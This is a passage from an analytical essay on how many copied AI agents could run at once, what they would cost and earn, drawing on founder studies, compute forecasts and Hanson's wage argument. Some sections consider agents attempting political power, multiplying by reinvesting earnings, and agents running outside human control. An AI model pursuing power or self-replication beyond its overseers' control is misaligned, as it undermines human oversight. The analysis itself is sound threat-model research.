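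The damage was large and lasting. Small startups became less likely to survive, while larger ones mostly survived but grew less, with sales about 60% lower on average. Becker and Hvide found that the deaths of managers who were not founders did less harm, which suggests that the disruption from a sudden change of management doesn't fully explain the damage. They conclude that founders contribute something a successor can't easily supply.

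This finding is the best evidence here that success depends on the individual. How it applies to agents depends on what the founder contributed, which could be ability, knowledge of the firm, personal contacts or commitment. An agent's ability is stored in its model, and its knowledge of a firm could be stored in notes, so a firm that kept backups could replace a lost copy with another that knew the same things. Customers' trust in a particular person would be harder to restore this way.

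Copying also reduces the advantage of being talented. A gifted founder is valuable partly because rivals can't hire the same person, but if an agent's talent comes from a model that anyone can rent, every competitor can have it too.

Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found evidence that replacing founders improved startups' performance, even though startups that replaced their founders did worse than those that kept them. Struggling companies may simply be more likely to replace their founders, so Ewens and Marx isolated the effect of replacement using changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. These changes affected how many outside executives were available for hire but didn't depend on how any one startup was doing.

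The two studies can both be right. A death removes a founder at a random moment, whereas investors replace one when they think the company needs somebody else, usually with a successor in mind. The companies also differed, since Ewens and Marx studied only those with venture capital. Together the results suggest that starting a company and running a larger one take different skills. An agent that was very good at launching products could still be the wrong manager for the company two years later, in which case its copies would be wrong for the job too.

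### Founders who tried again

Successful founders would nearly always succeed again if success depended entirely on the person, and would do no better than anyone else if it were pure luck. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) compared the records of founders backed by venture capital. Its sample covered several thousand companies from 1986 to 2003, according to strategy+business' *Success Breeds Success in Startups*. It counted companies as successes if they went public or filed to do so.

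*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner et al., 2010) reports that, all else equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 18% for first-time founders and 20% for those who had failed before. Another version of the paper (Scharfstein et al.) puts the rate for first-time founders at 21%. Proven founders therefore have an advantage of 9 to 12 percentage points over first-time founders, but about 70% of them fail with their next company.

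Founders who had failed succeeded 20% of the time on their second attempts, slightly more often than beginners, who succeeded 18% of the time. This is higher than we would expect if each founder had a fixed personal chance of success. In that case, the whole group would average 18% again on their second attempts, so if the 18% who had won the first time succeeded 30% of the time, the 82% who had lost would succeed only about 15% of the time. Those who failed may have learned from it. Alternatively, investors may have given a second chance only to the most promising of them, in which case the 20% figure overstates how much founders learn from failing.

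As a rough guide, copies of a proven founder could succeed at most 30% of the time in this market. Some of a proven founder's advantage may come from other people's expectations. Gompers and colleagues suggest that suppliers and customers commit more readily to a founder they believe has good timing, which makes success more likely. Copies could benefit from this if their model had a good reputation, though one notorious failure could damage it for all of them.

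Gompers and colleagues identified a skill at choosing the right industry at the right time. This skill would lose much of its value if an AI agent that had it were copied. A thousand copies would tend to enter the same industry in the same year, and most would then find the market crowded with other copies.

### Age and industry experience

The most successful founders are middle-aged on average. An agent would fit the popular but mistaken image of them as people in their early twenties with a great deal of talent and no experience. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used American administrative records to show that the founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new firms were 45 on average when they started. The pattern was similar in high-technology sectors, in well-known startup regions and among companies with a successful exit. According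 to *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*, NBER's summary of an earlier version, the data covered 2.7 million founders whose firms went on to hire at least one employee. Their average age was 42, so the most successful founders were slightly older than the rest.

Founders with experience in the specific industry succeeded at much higher rates, especially if that experience was longer or closer to what the new firm did. This is only a correlation. People who spend fifteen years in an industry also build up savings, contacts and a reputation with lenders, and the least capable may leave before then.

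An agent starts with much of what an industry has written down, which is more than most newcomers know. It lacks what people learn on the job and never write down, such as which buyers pay late and which regulations nobody enforces. Agents could learn some of this quickly if many of them already worked in the industry and pooled their notes. But contacts and credit history belong to particular people or firms, and an agent could use them only if a principal who had them allowed it to.

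### Where human experience stops being a guide

All of these rates describe humans, and agents differ in ways that could improve their odds. A human founder gives up a salary for years, so few people can afford to try more than two or three times. An agent needs no salary, although somebody has to pay for its computing power. It also has no savings to lose, so the risk that puts individuals off startups wouldn't deter it. An agent's owner can fund thousands of unlikely ventures and live off the profits from the few that succeed.

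An agent could also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, more than four times the 2,000 or so that a full-time employee works, and it works faster. The extra hours help with writing software or reading contracts, but they don't make a customer reply sooner or a regulator issue a licence faster.

Perhaps the most important difference is that copies can share what they learn. A person who fails applies the lesson to one or two later ventures at most, while an agent's notes could reach every other copy the same day. The value of sharing depends on the lesson. The gap between 20% and 18% in Lerner's figures suggests that the lessons of one failure do little to raise a founder's chance of going public. Azoulay and colleagues' findings suggest that long experience in one industry helps far more. A thousand copies might therefore improve their odds considerably by pooling what they learn in the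 same trade, but perhaps not by comparing unrelated failures.

Other differences put agents at a disadvantage. Among human founders, someone is usually willing to pursue a strange idea that turns out to be right, whereas copies of one model would tend to all dismiss the same ideas. Most of the human success rates also come from people who could already sign contracts, own shares or command troops.

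### A million attempts at one chance in a million

Copying seems to let AI agents overcome poor odds by making many attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance and a million attempts, this is about 63%, made up of a 37% chance of exactly one success and a 26% chance of two or more. Three million attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 95%.

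Attempts are independent if one copy's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Attempts by copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest. If the copies fall into groups whose members always succeed or fail together, each group counts as a single attempt.

| Copies in each group | Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
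|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |

In every row, an average of one copy succeeds, but the rows differ in how the successes cluster. In the last row, almost certainly no copy succeeds, with a tiny chance that all million do. Real copies would have different instructions, notes and customers, so they would fail partly for different reasons. The true figure therefore lies somewhere between the extremes.

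A base rate measured on humans can be especially misleading when applied to copies of a single AI agent. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a gift that gives them a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a great fortune, and that everyone else has no chance. The base rate is then one in a million. A million different people would include about a thousand with the gift, and there would be a 63% chance that at least one makes a fortune. Now suppose one person is chosen at random and copied a million times. There is a 99.9% chance that the original lacks the gift, in which case every copy fails. Otherwise, about a thousand copies would succeed.

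A developer who could recognise the talent in advance would copy only agents that had it, and those copies would be much more likely to succeed. This is the best reply to the objection that copies share their weaknesses, because they also share their strengths. Evidence from humans suggests that the talent is hard to recognise. Most founders backed by professional investors fail, even among those who have succeeded before. But developers can test an agent thousands of times, which nobody can do with a founder, so they might eventually choose better than investors do, at least for abilities that show up in short tests.

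Competition for a single prize also lowers the figure. Suppose a million equally able people compete for one position that somebody is certain to win, so each has a one-in-a-million chance. If a million equally able copies join them, each contender's chance falls to one in two million, and the chance that some copy wins is 50% rather than 63%. If the humans have advantages that make each of them ten times as likely to win as a copy, the chance that some copy wins falls to about 9%. In either case, at least 999,999 copies will have used computing time without winning. More people can make great fortunes than can become president, but a new market may still have room for only a few winners.

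One failure can also prevent later attempts. Suppose the copies try one after another, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing so publicly that the authorities stop all the others. Such a failure is a thousand times as likely as a success on every attempt, so the chance that a success comes first is only about 0.1%, however many copies are waiting. Attempts to gain political power would be particularly vulnerable, since a government that uncovers one plot will look for more. If all the copies tried at once, the first failure would come too late to stop most of them, but this would require enough computing power to run a million agents simultaneously.

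## How many agents could run at once

The population argument needs enough computing power for far more than a million agents. Estimates of how many could run all use some version of one formula:

number of agents = available inference compute ÷ compute used by one agent

The available computing capacity and the capacity one agent needs can both be measured in arithmetic operations per second, bytes of memory, or tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Published estimates of how many agents could run at once range from under a million to several billion, partly because people count different hardware and partly because they disagree about how much compute one agent needs.

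### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, in his Cold Takes post, takes its inputs from the "biological anchors" report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much computing a human-like AI might need by comparing it with biological quantities such as the processing power of the brain. Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The rest is division:

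1. 10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running.
2. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is about 317 million years.
3. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population.

This estimate conservatively counts a year of running as one human-equivalent year. A copy that runs nonstop at human speed works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so by hours worked the total is closer to 1.4 billion human-equivalent years.

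The calculation gives total running time, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast the hardware is. If the training run took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies at once. If it took four months, the machines must be three times as fast and could run about 950 million.

A tenfold change in either input changes the answer tenfold:

| Operations per second to run one copy | 10²⁹ operations to train | 10³⁰ operations to train | 10³¹ operations to train |
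|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 317 million | 3.2 billion | 32 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 32 million | 317 million | 3.2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million | 32 million | 317 million |

Karnofsky's estimate of the computing needed to run one copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His training figure is ten times her central estimate of the computing available for a training run in 2036, the year in which he assumes human-level AI arrives. Her central figures for 2036 would give only about 3 million copies, if a training run of that size were enough to produce human-level AI. Karnofsky says in a footnote that Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his. This is consistent with the 3 million figure because, on her central assumptions, human-level AI arrives later, after a much larger training run. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, training would have to take more than 10³¹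 operations to yield more than Karnofsky's 317 million copies.

So the number of agents that could run at once depends on how much computing power was needed to train the AI. If human-level AI needs much less training than Karnofsky assumed, it may come sooner, but its developer will have less hardware to run it on.

### Counting from the hardware that companies own

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) applies the formula to an existing company. They estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running its models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they also made an estimate from usage, combining ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day with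 the use of GPT-5 by other companies' software, and got about 20 trillion tokens a day. Their final figure was 19 trillion tokens a day.

One way to convert tokens into workers is to compare them with human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would match the thinking of about 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so a second method uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to complete a task. On METR's software tasks, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI could match 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

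The same hardware could run far fewer agents if each needs as much compute as a human brain, as in Karnofsky's calculation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each agent, 10²⁵ operations a day would support about 116,000 agents, a sixtieth of 7 million. (Epoch AI gives the gap as a factor of 500, which doesn't fit its own median.) At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴, it would support about 1.2 million. Training alone takes 10³⁰ operations in his scenario, and the chips that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 would need about 270 years to do that.

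OpenAI's chip fleet has since grown. Denain and colleagues assumed 1.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the total at 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI still used 44% of its fleet to run models, and the models needed no more compute, the median estimate would rise from 7 million to about 11 million.

These figures are estimates of how many human-level agents the hardware could run if such agents existed and used about as much computing as today's models. They are not counts of people whom AI could replace, because the estimate compares GPT-5 with humans only on tasks that GPT-5 can do.

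### Memory as the limit

A long-running agent needs fast memory as much as it needs processing speed. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process its whole history again at each step. Each running agent needs its own cache, so a chip can run out of memory while it still has spare processing power.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model. The range is wide because the chips generate fewer tokens when each request includes more earlier text. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to a million tokens, as it did for GPT-5, these totals correspond to between 2 million and 700 million people working at once. An agent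 on a months-long project would presumably need to include a lot of earlier text, so the number of such agents would probably be nearer the lower end.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in AI chips, to estimate how many agents could run at once. It calculates how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalents, manufacturers could build with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries, gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents on the best current models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

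The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, and they would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents at least elevenfold. But a weaker model is a poor substitute for a human-level agent, no matter how many copies run.

Li and Bye's totals cover the chips of every company and government in the world, and assume that all of them run agents. A single developer would have far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If they kept that share and used 44% of it to run models, as OpenAI did in 2025, they could together run between 3 million and 23 million frontier agents. Delays in building data centres could reduce the number further, because chips can't run agents until they are installed.

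Companies now run far fewer agents for their own purposes. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. This figure excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers, so it doesn't measure how many agents could run in total. But it indicates roughly how many agents a leading developer finds useful work for on one platform while its staff still direct most of the research.

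### Amodei's country of geniuses and AI 2027's million copies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a passage from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, he reasons, like Karnofsky, that the resources used to train a model can then run millions of instances of it. He says this matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. He expects each instance to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people.

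AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. That would equal 50 million people thinking at once, or about 830 million if the company used all of its computing power this way. The forecast assumes that humans think at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. Using Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute, the same copies would think almost 80 times as fast as a person.

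Both forecasts describe AIs above human level, which Amodei calls geniuses and the *Compute Forecast* calls superintelligent. Their counts still apply to human-level agents that need the same computing power to run. The *Compute Forecast* depends on large improvements in algorithms during 2027, and nobody has yet shown that such improvements are possible that quickly.

| Estimate | Hardware | Copies running at once | Human equivalents |
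|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One human-level training run, around 2036 | About 300 million for a year | 300 million, or 1.4 billion by hours worked |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | Not estimated | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | World's AI chips from 2025–2027 memory | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |
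| Amodei | One training cluster, around 2027 | Millions | 10 to 100 million for each million copies |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's compute, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 million |

The last column uses two different measures of human equivalence. Li and Bye count only hours, so their estimate doesn't rise if an agent works three times as fast as a person. AI 2027 counts only speed and leaves out the extra hours its copies could work at night. Counting both would make either estimate several times larger.

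### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Even with enough chips to run many agents, doing so may not be worth the price. GPT-5's list price in 2025 was $10 per million output tokens. If an agent uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, that hour costs $1 to $10. Epoch AI compares this with the $50 to $100 a software engineer might earn in an hour.

Agents also pay for the text they read, most of which they have read before. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, come from cached prompts. For one consultancy's agents, 96% of input was old conversation being reread. Sellers charge much less for cached text than for new text. If an agent writes 500,000 tokens in an hour at $10 per million and rereads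 10 million cached tokens at an assumed $0.10 per million, the writing costs $5 and the rereading $1. Rereading then makes up about 95% of the tokens but only a sixth of the bill.

The best agents of 2026 seem to cost more. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected hardware served paying customers at current list prices, it would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of 33 million agents, running nonstop, would work about 58 billion hours a year, and a fifth of 171 million would work about 300 billion. Dividing the lower revenue by the lower number of hours gives a price of roughly $45 per hour an agent runs, and dividing the higher by the higher gives roughly $18. An agent that works three times as fast as a person would therefore do an hour of human work for $6 to $15. This is still well below an engineer's wage but no longer negligible, especially if someone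 has to check the work.

At $18 an hour, running 300 million copies nonstop for a year would cost about $47 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. A developer with its own chips wouldn't pay list prices, but it would give up what customers would have paid for the same computing time, so it would have to decide that its own use of the copies was worth more. List prices would also fall long before anyone sold that many hours.

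### Whether the first human-level agents would be few

Karnofsky wrote in 2022, when models mostly answered immediately. Since late 2024, developers have improved performance a lot with reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate working before they answer, making each answer more expensive. An early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, cost around $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. If the first human-level agents cost that much for each hour of human work, $10 billion would buy only about 1,700 human-equivalent years. At $10 an hour, it would buy 500,000. If each agent needed a thousand times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, his calculation would give about 317,000 copies, enough workers for a very large company but too few to rival humanity.

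An estimate based on how developers train language models also gives a smaller number. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text, while generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. The computing used for training could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. If the training text was 30 trillion tokens, the same computing could generate 90 trillion. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute would produce about 60 million tokens in a working year, so 90 trillion tokens would equal 1.5 million human-equivalent years. At GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, they would equal between 45,000 and 450,000 human-equivalent years.

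This is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Karnofsky's figure. His inputs imply training on about a thousand times as much data, which would be possible only if the AI also learned from enormous amounts of practice. Developers are moving in that direction, since reasoning models learn partly by repeatedly attempting problems. Such practice adds to the computing used in training without increasing the computing needed to run the finished model, so the rule of thumb probably underestimates how many agents a newer model's training computers could run.

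How long the agents would remain scarce depends on how fast they get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell about 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Research from September 2026 by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised by Epoch AI, found that prices fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. At a 13-fold annual fall, an agent that cost $3,000 an hour would cost $231 after one year and $18 after two. It would become cheaper than a $50-an-hour employee after about 19 months. At a 5-fold annual fall, this would take about two and a half years.

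These rates come from benchmarks with short, checkable answers, and the price of work that lasts for months may fall more slowly. The price of reaching a given score on a mathematics benchmark can fall because developers have learned to build small models that are good at mathematics. That wouldn't necessarily help an agent deal with an unfamiliar supplier.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The first human-level agent will by definition be a frontier model, so it will be as expensive to run as one. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The number of copies that a model's training computers could run would therefore rise by two thirds a year if running costs grew threefold, and fall by more than two thirds if they grew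 18-fold. Prices are only a rough proxy for the computing needed to run a model, but they suggest that Karnofsky's large initial population is far from guaranteed.

The objection therefore weakens Karnofsky's claim about timing more than his claim about numbers. He expects hundreds of millions of copies as soon as the first human-level system exists. It seems at least as plausible that a few hundred thousand expensive copies would come first, followed two or three years later by tens of millions of cheap ones. That delay would matter a great deal because governments, companies and courts would have time to see how the agents behave while there are few of them, and other developers would probably have their own models before the large population arrived. Some developers might also use the falling price to run a few better agents instead of many human-level ones, as developers have mostly done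 so far.

### Growth by reinvestment

Karnofsky thinks that if AI copies spend their earnings on hardware to run more copies, the population could quickly reach billions. The copies could also research ways to use the hardware more efficiently, which would increase the population further.

An example shows why the first of these loops looks powerful. Suppose each agent earns twice what its computing costs, customers pay at the end of each month, and all the income goes to renting computing power for the next month. The population then doubles every month. A thousand copies would become 4 million in a year. A million copies would pass 171 million in the eighth month, and 171 million is the upper end of Li and Bye's estimate of how many agents could run on all the AI chips made from three years of memory production.

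The example assumes that agents can always rent more hardware at the same price, but the world's supply grows much more slowly than the example requires. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents has recently grown faster, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as processing speed. The total number of agents can't outgrow the supply of hardware for long unless each agent needs less computing. One group of agents can grow faster than the supply only by outbidding other users, which raises the price of computing and reduces the profit that pays for growth. The agents' hourly earnings will probably fall at the same time.

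The 4.6-fold growth may not last. A summary of Li's findings in the Russian technology press, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), attributes much of it to Nvidia's switch to a new generation of chips. By Epoch AI's model, a GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200 from the previous generation, but the next switch, to Vera Rubin chips, will multiply capacity by only about 2.2. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the output that Epoch AI's index predicted. The memory maker Micron also expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

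Electricity also limits how many agents could run at once. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. At the ratio of workers to chips in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, one gigawatt would support about 13 million digital workers, and a billion of them would need almost 80 gigawatts, about 40 times what OpenAI had. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the real requirement would be lower. But the largest single data centres are only now approaching one gigawatt, and a power station can't be built in a month, even with plenty of money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which would still be very fast growth.

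Karnofsky's second loop, through better software, is harder to limit because it needs no new chips. OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If spending kept growing at that rate, and the price of human-level work fell 5- to 13-fold a year, the money would pay for 15 to 39 times as many agents each year. Hardware growth alone would add agents far more slowly. But extra copies may not speed up the research in proportion to their number. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues, according to the organisation's summary of his work, that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

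AI companies, which are run by people, already sell their models' work and spend much of the income on chips. Li and Bye report that the leading developers' revenues have recently grown fivefold a year, a rate that would bring them to roughly $1 trillion annually by the end of 2027. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Agents trying to increase their numbers would have to compete with these companies to rent hardware, and the companies also have investors' money to spend. METR estimated in 2024 that agents outside human control might reach the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

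Almost all the totals in the hundreds of millions are for agents running on hardware whose owners choose what it does. A company that runs ten million agents can have them all answer customers' questions, and can stop renting to a client who doesn't pay. The number of agents the chips can run doesn't determine whether the agents inside these companies would ever act as one force, or whether they would gain anything for themselves by working.

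## What the agents could earn

Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that each AI might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. He thinks a huge population of such AIs could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would match it if each produced $400,000 a year, which is what a trader earns and more than a typical scientist does. If the copies worked nonstop, they would do 1.4 billion human-equivalent years of work each year, and would need to produce only about $86,000 for each of those years. Both calculations assume that skilled work would still sell for today's price after hundreds of millions of new workers began offering it, but traders and engineers earn a lot partly because few people can do what they do.

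### Why copying drives pay down

The main economic objection comes from *If Uploads Come First* (1994) by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson wrote about "uploads", computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. Like AI agents, uploads can be copied along with their skills, so much of his reasoning about pay applies to both.

He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no possessions or job and would also have to earn its living from contract law. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earned far more than that, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its hardware. Each copy then faces the same choice. Every extra lawyer lowers what lawyers can charge, but copying stays worthwhile until pay falls to the minimum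 that a copy would accept.

Hanson argues that even if most uploads refused, a few willing ones would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. Pay for contract lawyers would quickly fall to near the lowest wage that any capable upload would accept. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even though there were more lawyers in total, and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of the same upload. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson extends this to a whole economy, in which most uploads earn little more than it costs to run them.

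The minimum is probably even lower for AI agents. Uploads begin with human tastes for comfort and leisure, which would hold wages up until copies of uploads with more modest tastes outnumbered the rest. An agent's owner can run another copy whenever it would bring in more than it costs, so pay should fall towards the price of hardware and electricity. In a 2000 mailing-list post, Hanson agreed with this description, provided enough competitors had entered the market. He added that the same happens with any innovation that everyone can use.

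Someone replied on the same list that uploads would also spend money, which would raise the demand for labour and support wages. The extra spending would create more work, but if anyone can make another copy at the same cost, extra copies would do that work and the wage would not rise. The objection is stronger if hardware is scarce, although the higher pay for an hour's work would then go mostly to whoever owns the hardware.

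Hanson also gives reasons pay might fall slowly. People learn most of a job from their co-workers, so each trade takes time to absorb newcomers. Copies of one mind may lack the variety that creative trades need. Prices may also stay above running costs long enough to recover the cost of training, as they do for software.

### An example with a growing number of copies

Suppose 1,000 people do one kind of contract work for $60 an hour. Each works 2,000 hours a year, so customers spend $120 million a year. Suppose customers spend that amount whatever the price, so they buy twice as many hours when the price halves. Now add AI copies that do the same work, each for 2,000 hours a year at a running cost of $10 an hour. For simplicity, assume the original 1,000 people stay in the trade whatever it pays.

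| Copies | Price of an hour | Yearly profit per copy | Yearly profit of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $59.94 | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $30 | $40,000 | $40 million |
| 2,000 | $20 | $20,000 | $40 million |
| 3,000 | $15 | $10,000 | $30 million |
| 5,000 | $10 | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, the copies do five sixths of the work and make no profit. Customers get six times as many hours for the same $120 million. Measured by what they would have been willing to pay, they gain about $215 million a year. Of this, $100 million is pay that the original 1,000 people have lost, as they now earn $10 an hour.

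Owners of scarce things can take part of the customers' gain. Suppose there are only enough chips for 3,000 copies. Companies that want to run more will bid up the rent on chips until an hour of an agent's work costs $15. The copies then make no profit, and the $30 million in the fourth row goes to the chips' owners. A firm with the only good archive of past contracts, or a name that clients already trust, could charge for access in the same way. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes a similar effect across the whole economy. If the number of workers grows much faster than the number of factories, roads and machines, each extra worker adds less to output and wages fall.

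A company that owned every copy could avoid the outcome in the last row by running fewer copies. In this example, it would earn the most, $42 million a year, by running about 1,450 copies and charging $24.50 an hour. Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their own numbers for this reason. Limiting copies only works if no rival has an equally good model, and the best models currently perform similarly. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work, the top six entries come from five developers in the United States and China and score between 41% and 45.9%. A customer who found one model too expensive could switch to another and lose little.

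So Karnofsky's virtual economy could be enormous if its work is valued at old prices but small if valued at what the work sells for. At the old price of $60 an hour, the work of the 5,000 copies would be worth $600 million a year, but it sells for $100 million, all of which goes to running costs. A population of agents could do more work than humanity does and have almost nothing left to save, invest or spend on politics.

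### Signs of falling pay on freelance platforms

Clients on freelance platforms compare sellers job by job, so cheap AI work should affect prices there early. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. In those categories, freelancers' education, work history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while their asking hourly rate became more useful. Clients apparently began to see freelancers as more interchangeable, as one would expect from Hanson's argument when a machine can supply their skills.

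Upwork (2026) reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13%, perhaps partly because the jobs were smaller. Total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65%. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7% of digital freelancers said that clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply, and 36.6% said they had been asked to fix or finish something that AI had produced.

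Pay has risen for some people who use AI. Upwork says that freelancers doing more complex work with AI earned 45% more than a year earlier. Pay could still fall later. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the jobs that suit them best, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Wages can fall once computers are able to do most jobs.

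*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. But Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) points out that budgets were 52% higher for fixed-price projects, while hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. The AI-related projects seem to involve more work rather than better-paid work. OpenAI and Upwork also have a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates well-paid jobs. All of these figures describe people who use AI, not agents selling their own labour.

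Employers may be cutting back first on the work that is easiest to copy. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) estimated American public companies' exposure to AI agents from how their share prices moved with agent use. Over the following months, job postings grew more slowly at more exposed companies, mainly for non-senior jobs. The effect on senior jobs was not statistically significant.

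### Being early, keeping a secret and winning a whole market

Hanson's argument depends on competitors being able to offer the same thing, so agents could earn much more where competitors can't. Agents that arrive early are one such case. In the example, the first copy makes about $100,000 a year and the last makes nothing. Hanson thinks that if uploads are very expensive to create, copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job, because they would have experience and a record that later ones lacked. In another post from 2000, he expected most of the first uploads to be corporate projects. The first human-level agents will presumably also belong to companies, which would collect the early profits.

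A second way to stay ahead is to know something that others don't. Jim Simons's Medallion fund did this for decades by finding small, predictable patterns in market prices. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66% a year before fees. Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, kept the fund at around $10 billion for years and regularly paid out the profits, because the trades would have stopped working with much more money. If $10 billion could have kept growing at 66% a year, it would have reached about $1.6 trillion in ten years and $250 trillion in twenty, more than the value of all the world's listed companies.

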